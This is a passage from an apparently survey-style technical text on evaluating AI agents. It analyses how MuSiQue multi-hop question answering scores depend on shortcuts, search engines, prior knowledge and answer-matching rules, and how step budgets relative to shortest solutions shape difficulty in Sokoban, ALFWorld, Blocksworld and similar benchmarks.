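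The twins may have their own shortcut, however. Han and colleagues removed the evidence for one hop from sets of MuSiQue paragraphs. A simple classifier ranked the complete set above the incomplete one about 92% of the time without following the chain, using features such as text length and word overlap with the question. Trivedi and colleagues filled each twin back up to 20 paragraphs with the same kind of distractor, so these features may be less useful as clues in MuSiQue-Full. Their own restricted models evidently didn't exploit them.

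One of Trivedi and colleagues' models broke each question into single-hop questions and answered them in order. It scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, roughly the decline expected from the probability argument. A model that answered directly from all 20 paragraphs scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. A shortcut would produce similarly flat scores, but they don't prove that the model used one.

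Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found a similar contrast with a newer model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on single-hop questions and then tested it on longer ones:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the published single-hop questions in order | 63.4% | 55.7% | 43.9% |
| Answering the whole question directly | 43.1% | 39.2% | 38.3% |

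Their results also show that a wrong hop doesn't always ruin the final answer, although the argument assumes it does. After more training, the model worked through a set of four-hop questions step by step and got 70.5% of them right. In 36.8% of all cases, or about half of its correct answers, the model got the final answer right even though at least one step differed from the reference. Some of these steps were probably correct but counted as different because the researchers accepted only one wording for each step. In other cases, the model may have recovered from a mistake, since it saw the original question again at the last step.

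### Why the filters can't guarantee anything about later models

The MuSiQue condition depends on the model M, which for the filter was Longformer, a 2020 model that can read long texts. If Longformer fails to answer a tail with the bridge entity masked, the tail may still have a shortcut that Longformer didn't find. Trivedi and colleagues found such shortcuts when they repeated the filter on the development set with models of the same kind, trained on the finished dataset. This time, 21% of the tails and 12% of the heads failed the filter.

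Tao and colleagues tested how much of the evidence newer models need. They gave 790 MuSiQue questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, first with all the paragraphs and then with one supporting paragraph missing. As a control, they removed a similar amount of irrelevant text instead. The last column below gives the share of removals that made a model fail, counting only questions it had answered correctly with all the paragraphs.

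| | All the text | Irrelevant text removed | One piece of evidence removed | Removals that made the model fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |

MuSiQue still depends on its evidence more than the other two datasets do, so the filters have had some lasting effect. But in nearly three-quarters of cases, the models could answer without a paragraph that was meant to be essential. Sometimes another paragraph may contain the same fact or point to the answer. A model may also already know the missing fact. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 25% of a MuSiQue sample exactly right with no paragraphs.

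Tao and colleagues also rebuilt MuSiQue questions to close these gaps, and tested each change on 73 of them. With the original questions, removing evidence made the models fail 23.3% of the time. Replacing the real names with invented ones and rewriting the evidence raised this to 57.9%, and adding complete rival chains that led to wrong answers raised it to 91.3%. With all the evidence present, the models still answered 82.8% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with 94.9% of the originals. So the models could answer most of the questions when they had to use the evidence, but the original questions often hadn't required it.

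This kind of test shows what a model can do without a paragraph, but the model may still use the paragraph when it is there. A model that correctly answers an original four-hop question may therefore have reasoned through all four hops, but the correct answer is weak evidence that it did.

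## What does MuSiQue test once an agent has to search for the evidence?

Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from 2026, answers 47% of a sample of MuSiQue questions when it searches the 20 paragraphs supplied with each one, and 27% of the same questions when it searches Wikipedia. Researchers report both figures as MuSiQue scores, and they do the same when a model reads all the supplied paragraphs at once without searching. When an agent has to search, much of its score depends on the search engine, and some of the rest depends on what the model learned in training and how strictly the scoring program compares its answer with the reference.

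### Three settings behind one name

In the original setting, with all 20 paragraphs in the prompt, the model only has to pick out the useful ones and combine them.

The second setting puts the 20 paragraphs behind a search tool. The agent has to write queries and judge when it has enough evidence, but those 20 always include the paragraph for every hop. In the third setting, the agent searches Wikipedia and must find the right page among millions, including pages about people with the same name. A larger collection can also help, because a fact may appear in more than one place. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* found that when a search missed the intended paragraph for a hop, the retrieved text still answered that hop 15% of the time, as judged by a language model. Some collections are of intermediate size, such as the roughly 26,300 paragraphs that Bänziger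 and colleagues pooled from the development set.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, ran the same agents in the second and third settings. They used 200 questions and eight attempts at each. These are the results without an advisor:

| Model | Search within the 20 paragraphs | Search over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 10.4% |
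| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 26.7% |

Every model does worse when it searches Wikipedia instead of the 20 paragraphs, and the gaps between models shrink. Kimi K3 leads Qwen3-30B-A3B by ten points on the 20 paragraphs, but the two are level on Wikipedia. Being better at combining facts helps a model little if its searches don't find them.

Scores are much higher when the model reads everything at once. The three models Tao and colleagues tested this way answered 86% to 89% of questions correctly. Searching can't be the only reason for the gap, because the models and questions were different, and Polezhaev and colleagues limited the agent's reasoning to 60 words before each action and its context to 8,192 tokens. Unfamiliarity with the task may also matter. After reinforcement learning on searches within the 20 paragraphs, Qwen3-4B's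 score rose from 21.6% to 49.7%, above every untrained model in the table, but it reached only 19.7% on Wikipedia.

### One question, search by search

The question about the currency used where Billy Giles died has three hops. Here are two invented runs of an agent that searches Wikipedia for the answer:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1: where Billy Giles died | Finds the intended man, who died in Belfast | Finds a footballer of the same name, who died in Melbourne |
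| Search 2: which country that is in | Northern Ireland | Australia |
| Search 3: that country's currency | Pound sterling | Australian dollar |
| Final answer | Correct | Wrong |

In the second run, the last two queries are well written and return true facts, but about the wrong place. Someone who saw only the final answer might conclude that the agent can't chain facts together, although it chained them correctly from a wrong starting point. The agent couldn't easily have noticed the mistake, because the question gives only a name. The paragraphs supplied in the original test make clear which Billy Giles the question means, but nothing on Wikipedia does, so having to search there can make a clear question ambiguous.

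The opposite can also happen. If the footballer had died in Liverpool, the agent would have answered "pound sterling" and received full marks.

### Search-R1 and its successors

Many current search agents build on Search-R1, a training method that Jin and colleagues published in 2025. The model writes a query, a program inserts the results into its context, and the model continues until it answers. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the words the model wrote more or less likely, and leaves out the search results because the model didn't write them.

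The original Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so MuSiQue tested whether its search skill carried over to new questions. Its version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.6%. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) retrained it on a broader set of questions and tested it on 500 from MuSiQue. Their agents searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and received the top three passages. The retrained Search-R1 scored 19.0%, or 22.1% with an extra preparatory training stage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the small rise to 19.0% to the broader training data, though their matching rule, which accepts some longer answers, may also have raised the score.

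A single reward for the whole trajectory makes it hard to tell a good search from a bad one. If the agent finds the right page and then misreads it, the search counts as part of a failure. Kumar and colleagues' own method, CARL, divides the trajectory into segments: writing a query, noting down the useful part of the results, and finally answering. At the start of each segment, a second part of the model estimates the chance V that the final answer will be right. The credit for segment k is

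V(k+1) − V(k),

and the credit for the final answer is R − V(N), where R is the reward and N the last segment. The credits add up to R − V(0), so the method divides the same total among the segments.

In one failed episode, the agent had to find when a film's director was born. Its search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, but the agent noted down only the name. A method that assigns credit to individual steps gave the search +0.28 and the note −0.22. Qwen2.5-7B reached 30.4% on MuSiQue with this method.

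The limit on searches varies between these agents. CARL allows 15 segments. Each search takes two and the answer takes one, so the agent can search at most seven times. *ReSkill* allows four turns, which leaves room for three searches. Polezhaev and colleagues set no limit on steps, although many searches would eventually fill the context. On MuSiQue, the retrained Search-R1 averaged about 3.5 searches per question and CARL about 3.3, so a limit of three would have stopped many of their episodes early.

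### Why longer questions fail more often

CARL's success rate falls steeply as questions get longer. Kumar and colleagues also classified 100 of its wrong answers by hand:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| Errors caused by an irrelevant search result | 21 of 45 | 17 of 35 | 10 of 20 |
| Errors caused by a badly written query | 2 of 45 | 6 of 35 | 6 of 20 |
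| Other errors | 22 of 45 | 12 of 35 | 4 of 20 |

If each hop succeeded or failed independently, the rates in the first row would mean the agent gets each hop right 63% of the time in two-hop questions, 60% in three-hop questions and 56% in four-hop questions. Most of the fall in success therefore comes from having more hops, and a smaller part from each hop being harder. Badly written queries probably account for some of that added difficulty, since later queries have to include facts from earlier results. Ambiguity may also contribute. *MARCH* (2025) sampled 1,000 MuSiQue questions that several language models had classified as ambiguous and 1,000 that they had classified as clear. The ambiguous ones averaged 2.44 hops and the clear ones 2.07.

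Irrelevant search results account for about half of the errors at every question length, and Kumar and colleagues infer from this that BM25 fails at a steady rate. But because longer questions go wrong more often, irrelevant results cause errors on about 28% of all two-hop questions, 38% of three-hop questions and 45% of four-hop questions. A steady failure rate of 15% per hop would produce nearly the same figures (28%, 39% and 48%). With only 100 errors, the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that an agent's score could fall on longer questions even if its reasoning stayed equally good.

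Only 12 of the 100 errors came from combining facts wrongly. In another seven, the agent had the right information in its notes and still gave the wrong answer.

Changing the search engine tests this more directly. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BM25 with a commercial search service and left the agent unchanged, the agent's score rose from 30.4% to 45.0%. That gain of 14.6 points is larger than CARL's 8.3-point lead over the retrained Search-R1, so the search engine made a bigger difference than the training method. Retrieving more passages with BM25 helped much less, partly because the agent had only 256 tokens for its notes on each result. It scored 32.6% with five passages per search and 30.8% with seven.

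Retrieval errors can also affect training. In one example, the agent split the question correctly, but BM25 returned a passage about a different person with a similar name. CARL gave that search a credit of −0.31. Kumar and colleagues call this correct because the search lowered the chance of success. But the penalty applies to the agent's query, which may have been reasonable.

### Does a three-hop question need three searches?

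An agent that can search often doesn't need to follow every step of a MuSiQue question. One question asks when "the luxury division of the employer of Katsuaki Watanabe" changed the body style of the RX 350. The intended route goes from Watanabe to Toyota, then to Lexus, then to the date. But the question includes the car's name, so an agent can look up the RX 350 directly and ignore Watanabe.

An agent can also save a search when it already knows one of the facts, or when one page covers two hops. An article that says Billy Giles died in Belfast may also say that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. The agent in *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) is designed to skip ahead when one search settles two facts. It lists the facts it wants to establish, and after each action a checking stage counts how many of the next ones the result has settled.

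When a question has separate branches, an agent can search them at the same time. For example, to find when McDonald's first opened in Horndean's country, it could look up Horndean and the origin of the word "McDonaldization" in a single turn. This saves a turn, but the two searches still count as two steps. The agent saves a step only if one query happens to return both pages.

Agents trained to search selectively use fewer searches than a question has hops. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which Kumar and colleagues treat as a two-hop dataset, CARL averaged 1.21 searches per question and the retrained Search-R1 averaged 1.84. CARL was also more accurate, at 48.3% against 41.7%. Across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, there were about 370 test questions that the untrained model could sometimes answer without searching. CARL searched on 39% of these and got 87% right, while Search-R1 searched on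 83% and got 77% right. An unnecessary search can introduce a wrong fact.

On MuSiQue, agents make more searches than the questions have hops. CARL and Search-R1 made 3.3 to 3.5 searches per question, while the development questions average 2.65 hops. The extra searches may be second attempts after a poor result, or checks on an answer already found. Sometimes the rules require them, as when Polezhaev and colleagues made the agents in the table above search at least three times, although 104 of their 200 questions had only two hops.

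A question can therefore take fewer or more searches than it has hops. The minimum number of searches, L*, depends on the search engine and on what the model already knows, so it can differ between two models answering the same question. In Sokoban, the length of the shortest solution depends only on the board.

### What the model knew before it searched

To find out how much a model already knows, researchers give it the question with no documents, which they call a closed-book test. *Hi-Q* did this with 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The table sets its exact-match results beside scores from models that could consult something:

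| What the model could use | Model | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4o-mini | *Hi-Q*, August 2026 | 13.1% |
| Nothing | GPT-5 | *Hi-Q*, August 2026 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, through BM25 | Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, retrained | Kumar and colleagues, May 2026 | 22.1% |
| Wikipedia, through BM25 | Qwen2.5-7B with CARL | Kumar and colleagues, May 2026 | 30.4% |
| Wikipedia | Qwen3.8-27B | Polezhaev and colleagues, October 2026 | 26.7% |
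| A commercial search service | Qwen2.5-7B with CARL | Kumar and colleagues, May 2026 | 45.0% |
| The 20 paragraphs, through a search tool | Qwen3.8-27B | Polezhaev and colleagues, October 2026 | 46.6% |
| All 20 paragraphs in the prompt | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Tao and colleagues, September 2026 | 88.7% |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher on MuSiQue with no documents than the retrained Search-R1 did with Wikipedia. The samples and matching rules differ, so the gap means little, but a score in the twenties doesn't prove that a large model found anything by searching. Such a score is better evidence of successful searching by a small model, because Qwen2.5-7B without tools answered only 7% of the questions correctly in at least one of five attempts.

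A model's knowledge can also affect its searches. *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5's queries often included intermediate answers that no earlier search had returned. For instance, it might search for Northern Ireland's currency without first looking up Billy Giles. This saves steps, and the final answer may well be right, but the trajectory contains no evidence for the first two hops.

A model may answer a MuSiQue question correctly in a closed-book test for at least two reasons. It may have learned the separate facts from ordinary text and combined them, which is a real ability but doesn't involve searching. Or it may have seen the question and its answer during training, since the dataset has been public for years. The second case is *contamination* in the strict sense, but a closed-book score alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the first.

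Newer datasets sometimes remove questions that models can answer this way. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, gave its 1,604 questions to three models without documents and told them to abstain if they were unsure. It dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. Such a filter can go out of date, because a later model may know more. The invented names that Tao and colleagues substituted should last longer, since no model can have learned facts about people who don't exist.

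### Which answers count as correct

For the faulty question about which county borders Bancroft's, the only reference answer is "Haliburton County". All four answers below are true, and three common rules score them differently:

| Answer | Exact match | Contains the reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haliburton County | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Haliburton | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Haliburton County and Renfrew County | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
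| Renfrew County | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact-match programs usually clean up both answers before comparing them. Polezhaev and colleagues' program, for example, ignores capital letters, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", but it still rejects a correct name with an extra word. Kumar and colleagues use exact match too, but for names of more than one word they also accept an answer that contains the reference. This is more lenient toward wordy answers, but an agent could exploit it by listing many counties. F1 gives partial credit, sometimes for the wrong reason. "Renfrew County" gets half marks only because it shares the word "County" with the reference, and any false answer ending in "County" could score the same.

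The scoring rule can change a model's overall score by more than a new training method does. In *Hi-Q*, GPT-5 scores 25.0 closed-book by exact match and 37.6 by F1, a difference of 12.6 points. GPT-4o-mini scores 13.1 and 21.7.

No matching rule can fully correct for a bad reference answer. For the RX 350 question, the reference is "Sales began worldwide in April 2012", so an agent that answered "April 2012" would fail an exact match and get an F1 of 0.5. Tao and colleagues found that models answered "March 2012", which gets an F1 of 0.25 because only the year matches. Another question asks when three carmakers opened American plants. Its reference is 1981, so "early 1980s" fails.

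Some answers also change over time. Lexus has redesigned the RX 350 again since 2012, so it is unclear which redesign the question refers to. Another question is which team the BBC's African Footballer of the Year for 2017 plays for. The reference answer is the Egyptian national team, while models name his club, which changes whenever he transfers. The supplied paragraphs fix the date of the facts, but an agent that searches today's web may find newer facts and lose marks for a current answer. Polezhaev and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching a frozen copy of Wikipedia, though that copy may not match the version that MuSiQue's paragraphs came from.

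### Questions with no answer

All the scores in this section come from answerable questions. A wrong answer and "I couldn't find this" both score zero, so an agent that can't find the evidence loses nothing by guessing. Polezhaev and colleagues instruct agents in the prompt not to answer until they have enough evidence, but their scoring doesn't reward an agent for declining to answer.

The unanswerable versions of MuSiQue's questions, each lacking one fact, test this missing skill. The wording of the prompt can make them harder. The standard MuSiQue prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) begins with the statement that 18 documents cover the answer, and ends with an instruction to mark the question as unanswerable if they don't.

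MuSiQue's paired answerable and unanswerable questions work when the model reads the supplied paragraphs or searches only among them, but not when it searches Wikipedia. Removing the paragraph about Billy Giles's death from a set of 20 leaves the article online, so an agent with a good search engine could answer the "unanswerable" question correctly. Even Bänziger and colleagues' pooled collection would contain the missing paragraph, because the answerable version of the question supplies it. To test whether a Wikipedia agent knows when to give up, researchers would need questions whose answers are missing from the whole collection. This would also be harder than the original test, where a model can read all 20 paragraphs and be sure that a fact is missing. After ten failed searches of Wikipedia, an agent still wouldn't know whether the fact was absent or its queries were poor.

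## How does a step budget make the same task easy or hard?

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, assigned a cost to each kind of move in a set of ten-step block-stacking problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of the problems when the total cost of its moves was unlimited, but none of the same problems when the total had to stay within a margin above the lowest possible cost. A limit on the number of steps can have the same effect.

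### The budget ratio

The *budget ratio* is B/L*, where B is the step budget and L* is the fewest steps that complete the task. If the ratio is below 1, no agent can complete the task. If it is exactly 1, the agent must follow a shortest solution. A ratio slightly above 1 leaves room for a few mistakes, and a ratio of 3 or 5 leaves room to explore, go wrong and recover.

The small board in RAGEN's documentation has an L* of 4, so it can't be solved in three moves. With four, the agent has to go exactly left, left, down and right. With ten, the budget is 2.5 times L*, which let the agent in the printed record run into obstacles twice and still finish on its sixth move.

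Most test sets contain tasks of different lengths, so under a single limit the ratio between B and L* varies from task to task. The success rate can't exceed the share of tasks with L* no greater than B. If a fifth of the puzzles in a Sokoban set need more than 15 moves, even a perfect player can solve only 80% of the set with a limit of 15. A reader who doesn't know the puzzles' lengths will probably attribute the other 20% to the model's lack of ability.

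An agent can also lose an episode long before it reaches the limit. The solver in *CAST* computes N(s), the fewest moves needed to solve a board from position s. The number of steps left minus N(s) is the number the agent can still waste. A move along a shortest solution leaves this number unchanged, because both quantities fall by one. Walking into a wall reduces it by one, and a step in the wrong direction typically reduces it by two, since the player has to come back. A deadlock makes N(s) infinite, so no number of remaining steps is enough.

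### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, the agent gets each one right on 90% of its tries, and a failed try wastes one step but does no other harm. The agent succeeds within B steps if it has at most B − 10 failures before its tenth success. The probability of that is

Σ C(9 + k, k) × 0.9^10 × 0.1^k, for k from 0 to B − 10,

where k is the number of failed tries and C(9 + k, k) is the number of ways to distribute them among the ten steps.

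If half the errors can't be undone, as when a push in Sokoban causes a deadlock, each try has a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance of wasting a step and a 5% chance of making the task unsolvable. Extra steps can make up only for wasted ones, so 0.05 replaces 0.1 in the formula.

| Step budget | Budget ratio | All errors only waste a step | Half the errors are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
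| 10 | 1.0 | 35% | 35% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 70% | 52% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 89% | 57% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 58% |
| No limit | – | 100% | 58% |

The same agent looks poor with a budget of 10 steps, good with 12 and nearly perfect with 15. If half of its errors are fatal, extra steps stop helping almost at once. With no limit, the agent can retry each step until it succeeds or makes a fatal error, so it completes each step with probability 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Its chance of completing all ten steps is therefore at most about 58%, whatever the budget.

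ALFWorld is closer to the third column of the table and Sokoban to the fourth. In *Lost in the Grid*, nearly all the failed turn-by-turn episodes of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ended in a deadlock, so a larger step budget could have prevented very few of these failures.

Extra steps can help more in ALFWorld, because the agent can put down a wrong object and keep searching. They don't always help, because a real agent's tries aren't independent. An agent that keeps repeating the same few commands, as Jev often did, could use another 50 steps without making progress.

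### A longer task and a tighter limit

Papers use "hard" both for tasks with a long shortest solution and for tasks with little room for error. These two properties can have opposite effects. The table below shows the same 90% rule applied to a ten-step task and a fifty-step task.

| | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ratio 1.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| Budget ratio 1.2 | 89% | 97% |
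| Budget ratio 1.2, half the errors fatal | 57% | 7% |

When the budget equals the minimum number of steps, the agent almost never finishes the fifty-step task. With 20% more steps, that task becomes slightly easier than the ten-step one, provided the agent can recover from every mistake. The agent needs about 56 tries on average to complete fifty steps, so a budget of 60 leaves some room for more failures than average. On the ten-step task, three failures are enough to exceed the budget of 12, and this happens fairly often. But if half the errors can't be undone, each extra step adds another chance of ruining the task, and the fifty-step task becomes far harder whatever the budget.

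So neither L* nor the ratio describes difficulty on its own. A paper that gives only "long-horizon tasks" or only "a limit of 50 steps" leaves out information readers need to judge how hard the task is.

Zhang and Liu varied both the number of steps a problem needs and the budget. Their problems need between 2 and 12 steps and come from Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. Picking up a block uses 1 unit of the budget and stacking it uses 3, so one six-step plan can use 11 units and another 14. They used an exhaustive search to find the plan that uses the fewest units for each problem. They then set the budget at exactly that number, set it higher by a margin, or set no limit. They tested language models that wrote plans directly and their own method, which uses a language model to guide a tree search over possible moves.

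| Fewest steps in a plan | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no limit | 100% | 97% | 84% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1, cheapest cost plus a margin | 75% | 75% | 38% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, exactly the cheapest cost | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree search with GPT-4.1, no limit | 97% | 96% | 76% | 44% | 16% | 4% |
| Tree search with GPT-4.1, exactly the cheapest cost | 95% | 91% | 71% | 43% | 18% | 6% |

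With no budget limit, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on 12-step problems as on 4-step ones, so length alone had little effect on its performance. Its successful plans cost roughly a sixth more than the cheapest ones, which matters only when there is a limit. The budget had almost no effect on the tree search, which did worse on longer problems under every budget. Zhang and Liu attribute this decline to its preference for cheap plans. A search that makes a fixed number of attempts also covers a smaller share of the possible plans as they get longer, which would produce the same decline.

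On 12-step problems, DeepSeek-R1 does either far better or slightly worse than the tree search depending on the budget, so a single score would not show how the two compare.

Zhang and Liu also made some problems infeasible by setting the budget below the minimum needed to solve them. GPT-4.1 recognised this in 100% of two-step problems and 73% of twelve-step ones, although it solved none of the feasible eight-step problems with an exact budget. A model that called every tight budget impossible would score 100% on the infeasible problems, so to interpret GPT-4.1's rates we would also need to know how often it wrongly rejected a budget that was just sufficient.

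### Holding one kind of difficulty fixed

A benchmark can separate a task's length from the tightness of its budget by giving every task the same ratio of allowed steps to optimal steps. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated kitchen where agents make sandwiches, burgers and soup. An agent must reach the goal within 1.5 times the optimal number of steps for that instance, or the program stops the attempt and it fails. A 10-step recipe therefore allows 15 steps, and an 82-step recipe allows 123.

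Using the ReAct loop, GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks in which nothing takes time to cook. It averaged 58% on the six recipes with solutions of 10 to 24 steps and 30% on the four with solutions of 36 to 63 steps. Longer tasks were harder even when the ratio of step budget to solution length stayed the same, which wouldn't happen if each mistake only wasted a step. Some mistakes evidently set GPT-4o back further, since 45% of its failed attempts ended further from the goal than they had begun.

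Length was still what Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a "crude difficulty metric". GPT-4o completed 80% of the instances of a 24-step sandwich recipe but only 20% of the instances of a 23-step burger recipe that requires the ingredients in a strict order. Each recipe has only ten instances, so small differences mean little, but this one is large.

In a second set of recipes, food takes time to cook and a good agent does something else in the meantime. GPT-4o's success rate on these recipes was only 11%. The step limit is again 1.5 times the optimum, but the optimum is now based on good scheduling, so an agent that waits for a patty to cook uses up its spare steps. The same ratio can therefore be more demanding in one kind of task than in another, depending on what the optimal plan requires.

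*ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), also known as AgentCE-Bench, controls length and difficulty through the task itself. The agent fills empty slots in a timetable, shopping list or similar grid. The number of empty slots sets the length. Difficulty comes from decoys, which are options that satisfy the rules for their own slot but break a rule for the whole grid, such as a maximum total price. With no decoys, the number of steps agents took rose roughly in line with the number of empty slots. With the number of empty slots fixed at 15, scores fell as the number of decoys rose.

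The paper's "decoy budget" is the number of decoys, not a limit on the agent. Agents differed widely in how many steps they used. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 134 steps per task and scored 46.0%, while MiniMax M2 averaged 357 steps and scored 44.1%. A limit of 200 steps would probably have made their scores very different.

### Sokoban has one shortest solution length

In Sokoban, L* depends only on the board, and a search program can compute it before any model plays. *CAST* does this with A*, a search method guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. Researchers can then choose a step limit for each puzzle, or at least report the ratio that a common limit gives.

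Fu and colleagues gave their agents at most 15 steps, so their 84.3% success rate can't come from agents that wandered until they happened to solve the puzzle. A limit of 15 is 3.75 times the shortest solution length, L*, on a four-move board and 1.25 times L* on a twelve-move corridor. Any board with an L* above 15 is impossible to solve within the limit.

The limit also makes it harder to compare their score with GPT-6.1's 85.3% in *Lost in the Grid*. The solver's solutions there had a median of 19 moves, and a puzzle with a 19-move solution had a limit of 57. Perhaps half of those puzzles would have been impossible to solve under a limit of 15. The solver minimised pushes instead of moves, so some puzzles may have solutions with fewer moves, and the true budget ratio was at least 3 for every puzzle.

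Limits expressed in turns can be much tighter than they look. Wei and colleagues allowed three turns, or nine moves, on puzzles that need at least five moves, so the budget was at most 1.8 times the length of the shortest solution. SokoBench accepted only the shortest solution, which amounts to a ratio of exactly 1.

### ALFWorld needs two baselines

In ALFWorld, the *informed baseline* is a planner that has the hidden list of facts, including where everything is, and it gives L*. The longest type of task is to put two objects in one place. At worst, the first object takes six commands: go to a closed cabinet, open it, take the object, go to a closed destination, open it and put the object inside. Fetching the second object from another closed cabinet takes five more, since the destination is already open. Washing, heating or cooling one object takes at most eight commands, counted the same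 way. An informed planner should therefore never need more than about 11.

This seems to conflict with a common description of ALFWorld. ReAct says a task can take an expert more than 50 steps, and Robotouille lists 50 as the length of ALFWorld's longest plan. These figures can't refer to the shortest solution, because a planner that knows where the objects are needs far fewer than 50 commands. If L* were above 50, the usual 50-step limit would make those tasks infeasible. The figures make more sense as the number of steps taken by an expert that has to search for the objects. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert failed to finish 12 of the 134 unseen games within 60 steps. Robotouille's 50 may instead be the usual step limit.

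The *uninformed baseline* is a good planner that starts with only what the agent can see. The number of commands it needs depends on where it looks first and on luck. In an invented kitchen with 20 closed cabinets and drawers, a planner must find a mug, wash it and put it in the coffee machine. The mug is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places. An informed planner needs seven commands. A planner that must search uses two commands on each place it checks, then five more to pick up the mug, wash it and deliver it. If it never makes a mistake or checks a place twice, it needs 26 commands on average and 45 at worst.

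With a budget of B steps, this planner can check (B − 5)/2 places, rounded down. A limit of 20 steps lets it check seven of the 20 places, so it succeeds 35% of the time. With 30 steps it can check 12 and succeeds 60% of the time, and with 50 it always succeeds. At the 20-step limit, the planner fails in most kitchens because it doesn't know where to look, even though it makes no mistakes and the limit is almost three times the informed baseline.

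Finding an object is easier in a real kitchen than in this one, because many surfaces are open and a sensible agent looks for a mug near the coffee machine before it tries the bottom drawer. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) presents a planner that searches this way. When the planner doesn't know where an object is, it adds a placeholder for the object to its planning problem, with a list of places where the object might be. Checking a likely place carries a penalty of 1, and checking an unlikely one can carry a penalty of up to 6. The program judges likelihood by how closely a description of the place matches the task in meaning. The planner carries out the first action of its plan, reads the reply, crosses off any place it has searched and plans again. It isn't guaranteed to find the plan with the lowest total penalty, so it is a strong reference point for the uninformed baseline but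 not a strict minimum.

Trained agents seem to come close to the informed baseline. Four of Fu and colleagues' ALFWorld agents had success rates of 90% to 92%, and their successful episodes averaged between 8.1 and 9.7 steps under a limit of 50. In one game, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. Three of the eight runs of one trained version went directly to the toilet, found a bottle there and finished in five commands. Four others checked the countertop first and took six. The agents had trained on ALFWorld, so they may have learned where its designers tend to put things. The averages also leave out games in which the agent never found the object.

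It would therefore help to report an agent's steps alongside those of both an informed and an uninformed planner. If the agent takes 26 steps where the informed planner takes seven, it may still be searching as well as possible. But if the uninformed planner usually takes 12 in the same room, the agent is searching badly or wasting steps after it finds the object.

### What published limits permit

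MuSiQue has no exact L*, so the number of hops has to stand in for it. A question with a ratio below 1 may still be feasible, since one search may return two facts. *ReSkill* allows three searches, so the ratio is below 1 for the four-hop questions, which make up 17% of the development set.

The table puts limits from all three tests together. For ALFWorld, it uses the invented kitchen to show how much searching each limit allows.

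| Test | Limit | Used by | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 steps | *LifeMem* | Any task for an informed planner; 7 of the 20 hiding places for one that must search |
| ALFWorld | 30 turns, one command each | *CAST* | 12 of the 20 hiding places |
| ALFWorld | 50 steps | Fu and colleagues, *ReSkill* | All 20 hiding places, with 5 steps to spare at worst |
| ALFWorld | 100 steps | Cui and colleagues | All 20 hiding places, with 55 steps to spare at worst |
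| Sokoban | 9 moves | Wei and colleagues | A ratio of at most 1.8 |
| Sokoban | 15 steps | Fu and colleagues | Any board with an L* of 15 or less, if the agent wastes few moves |
| Sokoban | 3 times the solver's solution | *Lost in the Grid* | A ratio of at least 3 on every board |
| MuSiQue | 3 searches and an answer | *ReSkill* | 1.5 searches per hop with two hops, 1 with three, 0.75 with four |
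| MuSiQue | 7 searches and an answer | Kumar and colleagues | 3.5 searches per hop with two hops, 2.3 with three, 1.75 with four |

Comparing all three tests under easy and hard limits requires combining results from separate papers like these. Fu et al. and *CAST* each include both Sokoban and ALFWorld, but set only one limit for each test. The papers also use different models, prompts and training, so the table can show which limits are tight but not how much a tighter limit lowers any one agent's performance.

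A fair experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks under different step limits, such as 1.2 and 3 times L* in Sokoban. In ALFWorld, the limits would have to be multiples of the number of steps an uninformed planner takes. An informed planner uses seven commands, so a limit of 1.2 times that would allow eight, and success would depend mostly on guessing the right cabinet.

### When a different limit changes the winner

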